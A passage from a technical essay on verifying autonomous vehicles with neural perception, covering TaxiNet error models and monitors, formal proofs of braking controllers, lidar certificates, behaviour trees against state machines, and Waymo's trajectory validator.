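These calculations treat each picture as an independent draw from the table, but errors often persist from one picture to the next. If, at the second step, TaxiNet repeated its previous heading estimate half the time, perhaps because the same shadow lay across the taxiway, and otherwise followed the table, the probability of failure within two steps would rise from 1% to about 5.5%. A table measured on separate images can't be used to calculate this increase because it doesn't record which errors follow one another.

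Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the bright and dark images in the TaxiNet data and found that lighting was a strong source of persistent errors. Heading accuracy was 70% overall, but 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. In the dark, when the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified it as "centred, pointing left" 621 times and correctly 499 times. The controller in the two-step example would therefore turn such an aircraft off course more often than it kept it on course.

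The researchers built a table for each kind of light and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps. The figures are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
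| Drawn at random at each step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the risk calculated from a single combined table. This overstates the risk tenfold for an aircraft that taxis on a bright day and understates it by almost half for one that taxis at night. The result would be wrong even if the test data contained bright and dark images in exactly the right proportions, because real light doesn't change at random from one image to the next.

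Separate tables also make long journeys easier to analyse. The program summarises each 20-step block once, then combines the summaries by multiplying matrices. Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds, and analysing any sequence of blocks then took almost no extra time. An ordinary calculation for 64 bright blocks took 482 seconds.

If nobody knows the order of bright and dark blocks in advance, the researchers can still prove an upper limit on the probability of failure over *k* blocks, for suitable starting conditions:

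1 − (1 − 0.306)<sup>*k*</sup>

This limit is 52% for two blocks and 89% for six, so it soon stops being useful. Watson and colleagues also advise against taking the absolute numbers too literally, because the models are so simplified.

Their method only handles changes between conditions that someone has already measured, so it can't provide a row for fog if the data contain no fog. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. They recommend monitoring for such changes and repeating the process with new data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS by measuring the errors of an updated network and computing a new controller for it. The quality of the new controller still depends on the data used for those measurements.

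### What the network has to get right

A contract avoids probabilities by splitting a safety property into two conditions. In a 2018 example from Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The first condition is that the car stops within three seconds if the network reports red. A model checker can prove this from the braking logic and the car's motion. The second is that the network reports red whenever the light is red. If both conditions hold, so does the safety property.

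The second promise is harder to prove. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to prove such promises for small regions around known examples, where the network must always give the same answer. They succeeded for 177 regions in a collision-avoidance system for drones, although 52 of those proofs ruled out only particular wrong answers. Each network in that system has just five inputs and 300 hidden units. The contract does not cover inputs outside the proven regions, so a monitor has to trigger a safe response to them.

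A later study reversed the order of work. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, started from the controller and the aircraft's motion and calculated what TaxiNet would have to get right. The result is the weakest assumption *A*, which for every possible network *N* satisfies

*M* ∥ *N* is safe if and only if *N* satisfies *A*

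Here *M* is the controller and motion, and ∥ means that the two parts run together. The program finds *A* in four stages:

1. Let the network output any estimate at any time, however wrong.
2. Find every sequence of estimates that leads to a failure.
3. Work backwards to the last estimate that could have prevented each failure.
4. Forbid the estimates that make failure certain, and allow everything else.

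The resulting condition is more lenient than requiring the network to be accurate. With three position bands and three headings, TaxiNet has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is centred and straight, all nine are acceptable for one step, because no single command can cause a failure from there. If it is at the right-hand edge and pointing right, only the correct output and two wrong ones are acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left. Boeing, the study's industrial partner, is using conditions like these to help write requirements for the network.

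The aircraft's true position isn't available during operation, so the program also produces a version of the condition that uses only the network's estimates. This version is a state machine with seven states and can run as a monitor. For example, after one right turn from the centre, it accepts only estimates that lead to a left turn and aborts on any other.

The monitor can do this because the model's motion is completely predictable. It can calculate the aircraft's true position from the starting position and the effect of each command, without the camera. On a real taxiway, wind and worn tyres would make that position increasingly uncertain. A monitor that allowed for this would have to reject more estimates, and the paper notes that in some systems no condition on the estimates alone is enough.

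The monitor guarantees safety by aborting, so its practical value depends on how often it aborts. With the error rates in the paper's appendix, it would abort within two steps in nearly 8% of runs. In the model, these are exactly the runs in which the aircraft would otherwise have failed. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that an abort becomes almost certain if the aircraft taxis for long enough, though a more accurate network delays it considerably. The model treats an abort as the end of the run, so the proof doesn't cover whether a real aircraft could stop in time.

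The first TaxiNet model gave a 1% probability of failure within two steps, and this one gives 8% with the same heading table. The results differ mainly because this model has three position bands instead of five, so one wrong turn takes the aircraft to the edge. The real aircraft's risk does not depend on how a model divides position into bands, so a result that changes eightfold with the width of the bands is a poor estimate of that risk. Such models are more trustworthy for comparing two networks than for predicting how often either will fail.

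### A proof that covers every command

A learned policy that chooses the car's acceleration needs different treatment, because its outputs are commands and the car's motion is continuous. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) use a logic that describes program steps and differential equations together, so the proof doesn't have to divide speed and position into bands.

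In their design, a nominal controller requests an acceleration *a<sub>n</sub>* and a simpler safety controller decides what acceleration the car will use. The nominal controller can be any algorithm, including a learned one. The model represents it with a single line:

*a<sub>n</sub>* := ∗ ; ?(−*a*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *a<sub>n</sub>* ≤ *a*<sub>max</sub>)

The first half assigns *a<sub>n</sub>* any value, and the second discards values outside the limits. A proof about this line therefore covers every network whose output stays within the limits.

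The safety requirement is that the car must not exceed a critical speed *v<sub>c</sub>* at or beyond a critical position *x<sub>c</sub>*. For a red light, *v<sub>c</sub>* is zero and *x<sub>c</sub>* is the stop line. The theorem has the form

init → [model] guarantee

which means that if the starting conditions hold, every possible run of the model ends in a state that meets the requirement.

A simplified version of the argument shows how a proof can hold for every request. Let *B* be the safety controller's braking strength, *x* the car's position and *v* its speed. If the car started braking now, it would slow to *v<sub>c</sub>* at the point

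*p* = *x* + (*v*² − *v<sub>c</sub>*²) / (2*B*)

The safety controller has to keep *p* from passing *x<sub>c</sub>*. While the car brakes at *B*, *p* doesn't move, because the remaining braking distance shrinks by as much as the car travels. If the car brakes more gently or accelerates, *p* moves forward. The safety controller therefore calculates where *p* would be at the end of the next control period if it granted the request. It grants the request if *p* would not be past *x<sub>c</sub>*, and brakes otherwise. As with the Simplex switching rule, each decision leaves the car able to brake in time at the next one.

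The proof uses symbols instead of particular speeds and braking strengths, so it holds for any car whose values satisfy the stated conditions. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian checked five versions of the decision logic with the proof tool KeYmaera X and found that small changes in the logic could create dangerous special cases.

The proof does not show that *x<sub>c</sub>* is in the right place. A separate component calculates *x<sub>c</sub>* from what the car perceives, so the limit can still be wrong if the car fails to detect a pedestrian. The method therefore suits a learned driving policy when engineers have other reasons to trust the car's perception. The motion equations also leave out steering and assume that acceleration can change instantly.

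### Evidence that a small program can check

*Certified Control*, a 2021 paper by Daniel Jackson and colleagues, applies to perception the idea that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main controller, which may contain learned components, has to send a certificate with each proposed action, containing selected evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate and does no perception of its own, so engineers can realistically verify its code. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the approach with a certificate made from lidar readings.

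Suppose the hypothetical car is to continue along a path 3 metres wide and needs 21 metres to stop. Its certificate might contain one lidar reading for every 10 centimetres of the path's width, 30 in all. The monitor checks that the readings are recent, that they came from the lidar, that they leave no gap, and that each beam travelled more than 21 metres before it hit anything. These checks take only a few lines of arithmetic. The learned component has the harder task of selecting suitable readings from the hundreds of thousands a lidar may produce each second, and of identifying which stray returns are only rain.

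An ordinary guard treats an empty object list as a clear road, but here the network has to supply readings to show that the road is clear. If it misses a pedestrian, it still needs readings from beyond that pedestrian, and no genuine beam along that line can provide them. The certificate is then incomplete, and the car brakes. Black-Box Simplex is similar in that its monitor accepts only complete plans that it can simulate, but those plans concern the car's motion and not what is on the road.

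The proof is only as strong as the rule for accepting evidence. In this example, a post 5 centimetres wide could stand between two readings, and a branch could hang above the beams. A child standing beside the path doesn't interrupt any beam until stepping into it. A tighter rule would cover more hazards but also reject more journeys on which nothing was wrong. Engineers have to measure how often a working car would fail to assemble a certificate in heavy rain, because no theorem can determine it.

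Lidar suits this method because distance is a simple physical quantity. It is much harder to produce evidence that a traffic light is green, or that a police officer is waving the car through, in a form that a short program can check without a second network.

### How far the methods scale

Error tables, output contracts and hybrid proofs can be used with a network of any size, because none of them depends on its parameters. The number of possible situations is a bigger problem. TaxiNet's first model has 15 combinations of position and heading. A street with five other road users, each in one of 20 places, has 3.2 million combinations, and an error table needs enough labelled images of each one to fill its row. Engineers can merge similar rows, but they then have to justify doing so, and the TaxiNet results show how much a coarser division can change the answer.

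Deriving a contract scales somewhat better. With 303 possible network outputs, the TaxiNet monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. But that example has only one aircraft, no traffic and a very simple controller.

Proofs about the networks themselves have fallen further behind as the networks have grown. In their 2026 agenda for systems built on large general-purpose models, Zheng and colleagues say that applying formal verification directly to such models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend concentrating proofs on the interfaces around the model, where engineers can state what a correct output would be. They also argue that a verified property of a network is useful in practice only if someone connects it to a requirement on the whole system.

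The agenda proposes a written contract for each interface. For a pedestrian detector, the contract would list the sensor quality, timing and driving conditions the detector needs, and the error rates or sets of answers to expect when those requirements are met. A general-purpose model could draft the contract, but an independent check would have to confirm that its terms are consistent and match how the system behaves. The agenda also treats contracts as versioned documents that change with the network and its training data. Otherwise a team could retrain its detector, as in the TaxiNet example, and keep relying on a proof about the old one.

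## Behaviour trees, arbitration and end-to-end policies compared with state machines

A contract for a pedestrian detector doesn't depend on the logic that uses its output. That logic can be a hierarchical state machine, but there are alternatives. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in order of priority, and an arbitration scheme ranks or scores the available behaviours at every step. An end-to-end policy is a single network that turns sensor data into driving, so it leaves far fewer decisions to hand-written logic.

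### How a behaviour tree runs

Behaviour trees came from the computer-game industry, where they controlled characters. The leaves of a tree are conditions, such as "bus ahead?", and actions, such as "wait". The root sends a signal called a tick down the tree at a fixed rate, say ten times a second. Each node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running to its parent. An action returns running while it is under way, and a condition returns only success or failure.

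The nodes above the leaves determine which leaves receive the tick. Colledanchise and Ögren define several kinds, and the two main ones tick their children from left to right.

| Node | Goes on to the next child after | Stops and returns the child's value after | Returns if no child stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Success | Failure or running | Success |
| Fallback | Failure | Success or running | Failure |

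An action that no longer receives ticks stops, so a branch further left can interrupt one further right at any tick.

### The bus stop as a tree

A small part of the hypothetical car's supervisor could be a fallback node with three children:

- a sequence of "fault present?" and "drive slowly"
- a sequence of "bus ahead?" and "wait"
- the action "keep in lane"

Suppose a bus has halted ahead and the sensors are working. On each tick:

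1. The root ticks the first sequence. "Fault present?" returns failure, so the sequence does too.
2. The root ticks the second sequence. "Bus ahead?" returns success, so the sequence ticks "wait", which returns running.
3. The root stops there and returns running. "Keep in lane" receives no tick.

When the bus leaves, "bus ahead?" fails and the next tick reaches "keep in lane", so the tree needs no "resume" trigger. If the lidar stops sending data at the same instant, "fault present?" succeeds first and the car drives slowly. Branch order resolves this conflict, which state-machine tools resolve in different ways.

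However, this tree keeps no record of earlier ticks. If the lidar software reports a fault for one tick, the car drives slowly for a tenth of a second and then returns to normal speed. A state machine that entered DEGRADED on the same fault would stay there until another transition led out. To get the same result from the tree, the designer has to latch the fault in a variable.

The tree also has to handle actions that fail. Suppose "drive slowly" returns failure because its planner finds no path. The first sequence then fails, the root tries the next branches, and the car may continue in its lane at normal speed with a broken lidar. The designer can prevent this by replacing "drive slowly" with a second fallback node that contains "drive slowly", "pull over" and "stop in lane", as long as "stop in lane" never returns failure.

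Another arrangement puts safety first in a sequence. Colledanchise and Ögren, in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a drone whose first subtree keeps it above 1,000 feet and whose second carries out the mission. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> describe the drone's motion under each subtree, and let *S*<sub>1</sub> be the set of situations in which the first returns success. The combined motion is then

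*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) if *x* ∈ *S*<sub>1</sub>, and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) otherwise

Engineers can rewrite the mission subtree without changing the altitude subtree. This design is the Simplex architecture expressed as a behaviour tree, with the altitude subtree as the fallback controller, and it has the same weaknesses. The altitude subtree must take over while the drone can still recover, and Colledanchise and Ögren warn that the drone may chatter at the edge of *S*<sub>1</sub>.

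### Why a tree can be easier to change

In their book, Colledanchise and Ögren compare a state machine's transition to the "goto" command of early programming languages, which jumps to another part of the program and continues from there. A behaviour tree's tick works more like a function call. The child runs and returns control to its parent, which determines what happens next. The programmer who writes an action therefore doesn't need to know which action will follow it.

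This matters most when a robot has to react to many events. An engineer who removes a state has to revise every transition that led to it. Grouping states into super-states helps, but in the book's example of a humanoid robot, every pair of states inside a group still needs transitions. In a behaviour tree, a subtree returns the same three values as a single action, so an engineer can replace "wait" with a subtree of ten nodes without changing the rest of the tree. The developers of iQmatic, a self-driving lorry project led by Scania, chose behaviour trees because they found them readable and easy to maintain.

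The book also lists disadvantages. The software that runs a tree can be complex to write, the tools are less mature, and checking every condition on every tick can take a lot of resources. A robot that repeats a fixed routine in a predictable place gains nothing from a tree.

Behaviour trees and state machines can produce the same behaviours. Colledanchise and Ögren show how to convert each into the other without changing its behaviour. But their general method for converting a state machine into a tree keeps the current state in a shared variable, so the tree also depends on stored state.

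### Tasks that suit explicit states

*Flexible Behavior Trees*, which is partly a defence of hierarchical state machines, argues that a tree's modularity has limits. Its example is a fallback node with the children "not hungry?", "eat sandwich" and "eat apple". An engineer later expands "eat sandwich" into a sequence: unwrap it, eat it, throw away the wrapper. If the bin is full, the last step fails, so the sequence fails and the robot eats the apple as well.

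The problem is that "failure" covers both a robot that ate nothing and one that ate but couldn't tidy up. A car could have the same fault if it tries "pull over here" first, falls back to "drive to the next lay-by", and counts switching on the hazard lights as the last step of pulling over. If the lights don't respond, the car will set off again after it has already stopped safely. In a state machine, each kind of failure can have its own labelled exit, which takes more work to draw but makes the designer choose what happens next.

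The paper also notes that a tree amounts to a long chain of "if, else if" tests, and that its order of priority becomes hard to see as it grows. It adds that loops are less visible because a tree has no arrow leading back to an earlier step.

Explicit states also suit situations in which the car must keep doing something after it can no longer detect the reason. After the Cruise car struck the pedestrian, it should have stayed still even when it could no longer track her. A behaviour tree with the condition "person detected near the car?" would let the car move as soon as the detection disappeared, whereas a state called "stopped after collision" lasts until a specific event ends it. A stored "collision" variable would work equally well in a tree, but the tree diagram may not show what sets or clears it.

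The proposed compromise is a state machine whose states can each run a behaviour tree. In a demonstration on a small wheeled robot, the state machine paused for a person to approve the path the robot had planned. This shows that the combination works, but not that it is safer or quicker to build than either notation alone.

### Counting the edits

In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) measured how much of each design an engineer has to change, counting each node or connecting line added or removed as one edit. A simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, had to fetch a cube and deliver it. The tree and the state machine used the same underlying skills. The researchers then added recharging when the battery ran low and docking at the end. They also added recharging to a larger task of finding and fetching five cubes.

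| Change | Edits to the tree | Edits to the state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Add recharging to the one-cube task | 8 | 8 |
| Then add docking | 6 | 6 or 8 |
| Add recharging to the five-cube task | 6 | 26 |

The paper gives both figures for docking. The state machine grows by six elements, and rerouting one existing arrow would account for two more edits.

The two designs produced much the same behaviour, in simulation and on a real robot. They differ in the last row because the state machine was flat, so the new recharging state needed a transition from every other working state. With a super-state around the existing states, one generalised transition could replace all of these. Counted in the same way, the change would then take about five edits: the super-state, the recharging state, a transition into it, a transition out of it, and the transition to itself that this design uses while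 an action is running.

Iovino and colleagues also analysed a hierarchical machine for the one-cube task, and adding recharging to it took 17 edits. However, they had built that machine to copy the behaviour tree node by node, so the figure of 26 is good evidence against large flat machines but weak evidence against hierarchical machines of the kind Harel invented.

The tree for the five-cube task also had more nodes and lines than the state machine, 153 against 114. A small edit to a tree can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a tree checks "robot at delivery station?" before "cube in hand?". The robot drives to the station, then leaves to fetch the cube, which makes the first condition false, so it turns back. Each condition is correct, but the robot keeps switching between the two actions and never delivers the cube.

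Edit counts don't measure how long people take or how many mistakes they make. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with end users. Participants rated both notations above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension, and the difference in preference was negligible. They rated state machines marginally higher for usability. These users were specifying missions, so the result may not apply to engineers looking for faults in a safety supervisor.

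The advantage of trees in large tasks may also matter less often than the last row suggests. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) examined open-source robotics projects and found that most kept their trees and state machines shallow and moderate in size. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) compared trees and state machines with two notations from automated planning and business management, and reported that robotics still had no widely accepted standard.

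### A safety supervisor for a Renault

*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) uses a behaviour tree as the safety supervisor of an automated Renault Mégane. The paper's software generates the behaviour tree from two analyses associated with ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. The first is a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause a hazard. Its AND gates become sequence nodes and its OR gates become fallback nodes. The second is a hazard analysis, extended to list the safe response to each hazard in each driving scenario.

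The finished tree identifies the scenario, checks for hazards and runs the matching response. The most serious hazards go on the left, where the tick reaches them first. If the safety analysis changes, engineers can regenerate the tree's structure, which helps keep the supervisor consistent with the analysis. They still have to write the test for each fault by hand.

One such test checked whether the car was exceeding its target speed. At first it gave many false alarms, because the car was briefly too fast whenever the planner lowered the target. The team had to tune how long the car could exceed the target before it counted as a fault, a limit that works much like a persistence count.

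The researchers then injected single faults in 47 tests and several faults at once in 33. The supervisor identified the right fault in 94% of cases on average, with average delays of 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. In most errors, it confused one fault with another, which is harmless only if it responds to both in the same way. In one test, a constant steering command pushed the car off its path, and the car stopped just over a second after the supervisor detected the fault.

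The supervisor can detect only one fault at a time because a fallback node stops at the first child that succeeds. If two faults together need a response that neither needs alone, this design will miss it. Conejo and colleagues did not test a state machine for comparison, so their results show that a behaviour tree can work as a supervisor, but not that it works better than a state machine.

### Behaviours that bid for control

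In arbitration, each behaviour has its own entry conditions, and a generic component, the arbitrator, chooses among those that apply. In *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme*, an invocation condition determines when a behaviour may start and a commitment condition determines when it may continue. The arbitrator can choose by fixed priority, in a fixed sequence, at random or by lowest cost. Arbitrators can contain other arbitrators, so the scheme is hierarchical too.

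A cost works like a bid. For driving in town, the cost in km/h is

*J* = −*v̂* + 10*n* + 5*c*

where *v̂* is the expected average speed, *n* is the number of lane changes the route will still require afterwards, and *c* is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. At one point on a simulated route through Karlsruhe, the car had to turn right but was in the left lane. Staying in lane cost −25.0 + 10 = −15.0 and changing lanes cost −33.4 + 5 = −28.4, so the car changed lanes. Later it made two lane changes in a row to reach an exit, although nobody had written a double lane change.

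An engineer can add a behaviour to this scheme without defining any transitions, but must still resolve conflicts over priority, partly through numerical thresholds. When the route needs no lane change, the scheme selects one only if the estimated speed gain exceeds 5 km/h. If a team replaces the paper's simple speed estimate with a learned one that underestimates the current lane's speed by 6 km/h, the car will change lanes for no benefit, even though nobody has edited a rule.

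The paper warns that costs must be comparable across behaviours and that a cost with many hidden aims makes decisions hard to understand. It recommends using cost arbitrators rarely. Its cost arbitrator also needs hysteresis to stop it from oscillating between behaviours. Because a commitment condition applies only to the behaviour already running, the arbitrator has to store which one that is, much as a state machine stores its current state.

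In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) added a verifier that tests a behaviour's command before the car carries it out. They deliberately made the invocation condition for a lane change too optimistic. Without the verifier, the simulated car began to change lanes at 1.9 seconds and hit a fast vehicle in the next lane at 5.3 seconds.

With the verifier, every behaviour also had to supply a fail-safe trajectory. The verifier checked whether that trajectory overlapped anywhere other vehicles could reach under worst-case assumptions. It rejected the lane change, so the arbitrator took the next option, staying in lane until the other vehicle had passed.

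Spieker and colleagues argue that safety in a behaviour tree depends heavily on how the nodes are arranged, whereas here it depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions. One verifier can cover many behaviours, including learned ones. But the lane change was a single constructed scenario, and the last-resort emergency stop skips verification, so a car could still stop on railway tracks. The verifier will also reject a collision-free path past a stopped school bus only if it includes the rule against passing and has correct information about the bus.

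### The case for a single learned policy

An end-to-end policy may wait for a bus because human drivers waited in similar scenes in its training data. It has no state called "waiting for a bus", so nobody has to define where waiting ends and overtaking begins.

The best argument for this approach is that traffic doesn't divide neatly into modes. Suppose a car is easing past a parked van while a cyclist comes the other way and a pedestrian looks about to cross. Three of the car's sub-states apply, but the supervisor has to pick one. A human driver would slow a little, give the cyclist more room and watch the pedestrian, all at once.

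A mode boundary can also turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in behaviour. If the overtaking rule requires a van to have been still for ten seconds, the car waits at 9.9 seconds and pulls out at 10. The supervisor receives only the facts its designers chose, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", while a network can use posture and gaze without anyone naming them. Hand-written rules also become harder to maintain as their number grows, because each new one may interact with all the others.

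Some measurements show that hand-written safety logic can reduce performance. SOTER's switching rule slowed its drone, and Perception Simplex usually stopped the car for an obstacle beside its lane. But these results concern cautious fallbacks, not manoeuvre modes. Testing whether manoeuvre modes limit a good learned driving policy would require running the same policy with and without them on the same roads.

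### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has adopted part of this argument. In a blog post, Waymo (2026) favours using fewer models so that it can benefit from the scaling that improved large language models. But it rejects a pure end-to-end design, in which one network turns raw pixels into steering commands, because the network's decisions are hard to understand. A separate onboard layer monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes, which Waymo calls non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, made a similar case against rivals' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has a competitive interest in that conclusion.

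Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based, unlike the supervisors in most of the designs above. Engineers can't check a learned validator line by line, and retraining can change what it accepts. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) says that its driving system, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates its driving all rest on one foundation model. If the onboard validator shares that model or its training data, it is less independent of the driving system and may fail in the same situations.

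Even an independent validator catches only the kinds of error it checks for. One that checks only for collisions, for example, can accept a path through a closed lane because the lane is empty.

### Which modes to keep

Hand-written modes are easiest to justify for responses that must not depend on the learned policy. A policy that has lost its cameras can't be relied on to choose how to respond. Training data will contain few examples of a car with a person underneath it, but it is easy to write a rule that the car must stay still until someone has checked. Such a rule also stays the same when the policy is retrained, and it suits model checking.

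Perception Simplex and RiskMonitor prevented simulated crashes, which supports placing some check around a learned driver. RiskMonitor is itself learned, so its result is better evidence for having a monitor than for writing one by hand. Neither experiment tested modes such as "waiting for a bus" or "passing a parked vehicle".

A designer could therefore keep DRIVE, DEGRADED and STOPPED and replace the eight sub-states inside DRIVE with a learned policy. openpilot's state machine is similar in that it controls who may drive and contains no manoeuvres. Replacing the sub-states removes most of the brittle boundaries, but also some useful guards. The hypothetical car could forbid a lane change while its lidar was lost because "lane change" was a state, and the transition into it could be blocked. With a single policy, the supervisor has to work out from each proposed trajectory whether the car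 is about to cross a lane line, so the rule now depends on knowing where the lines are.
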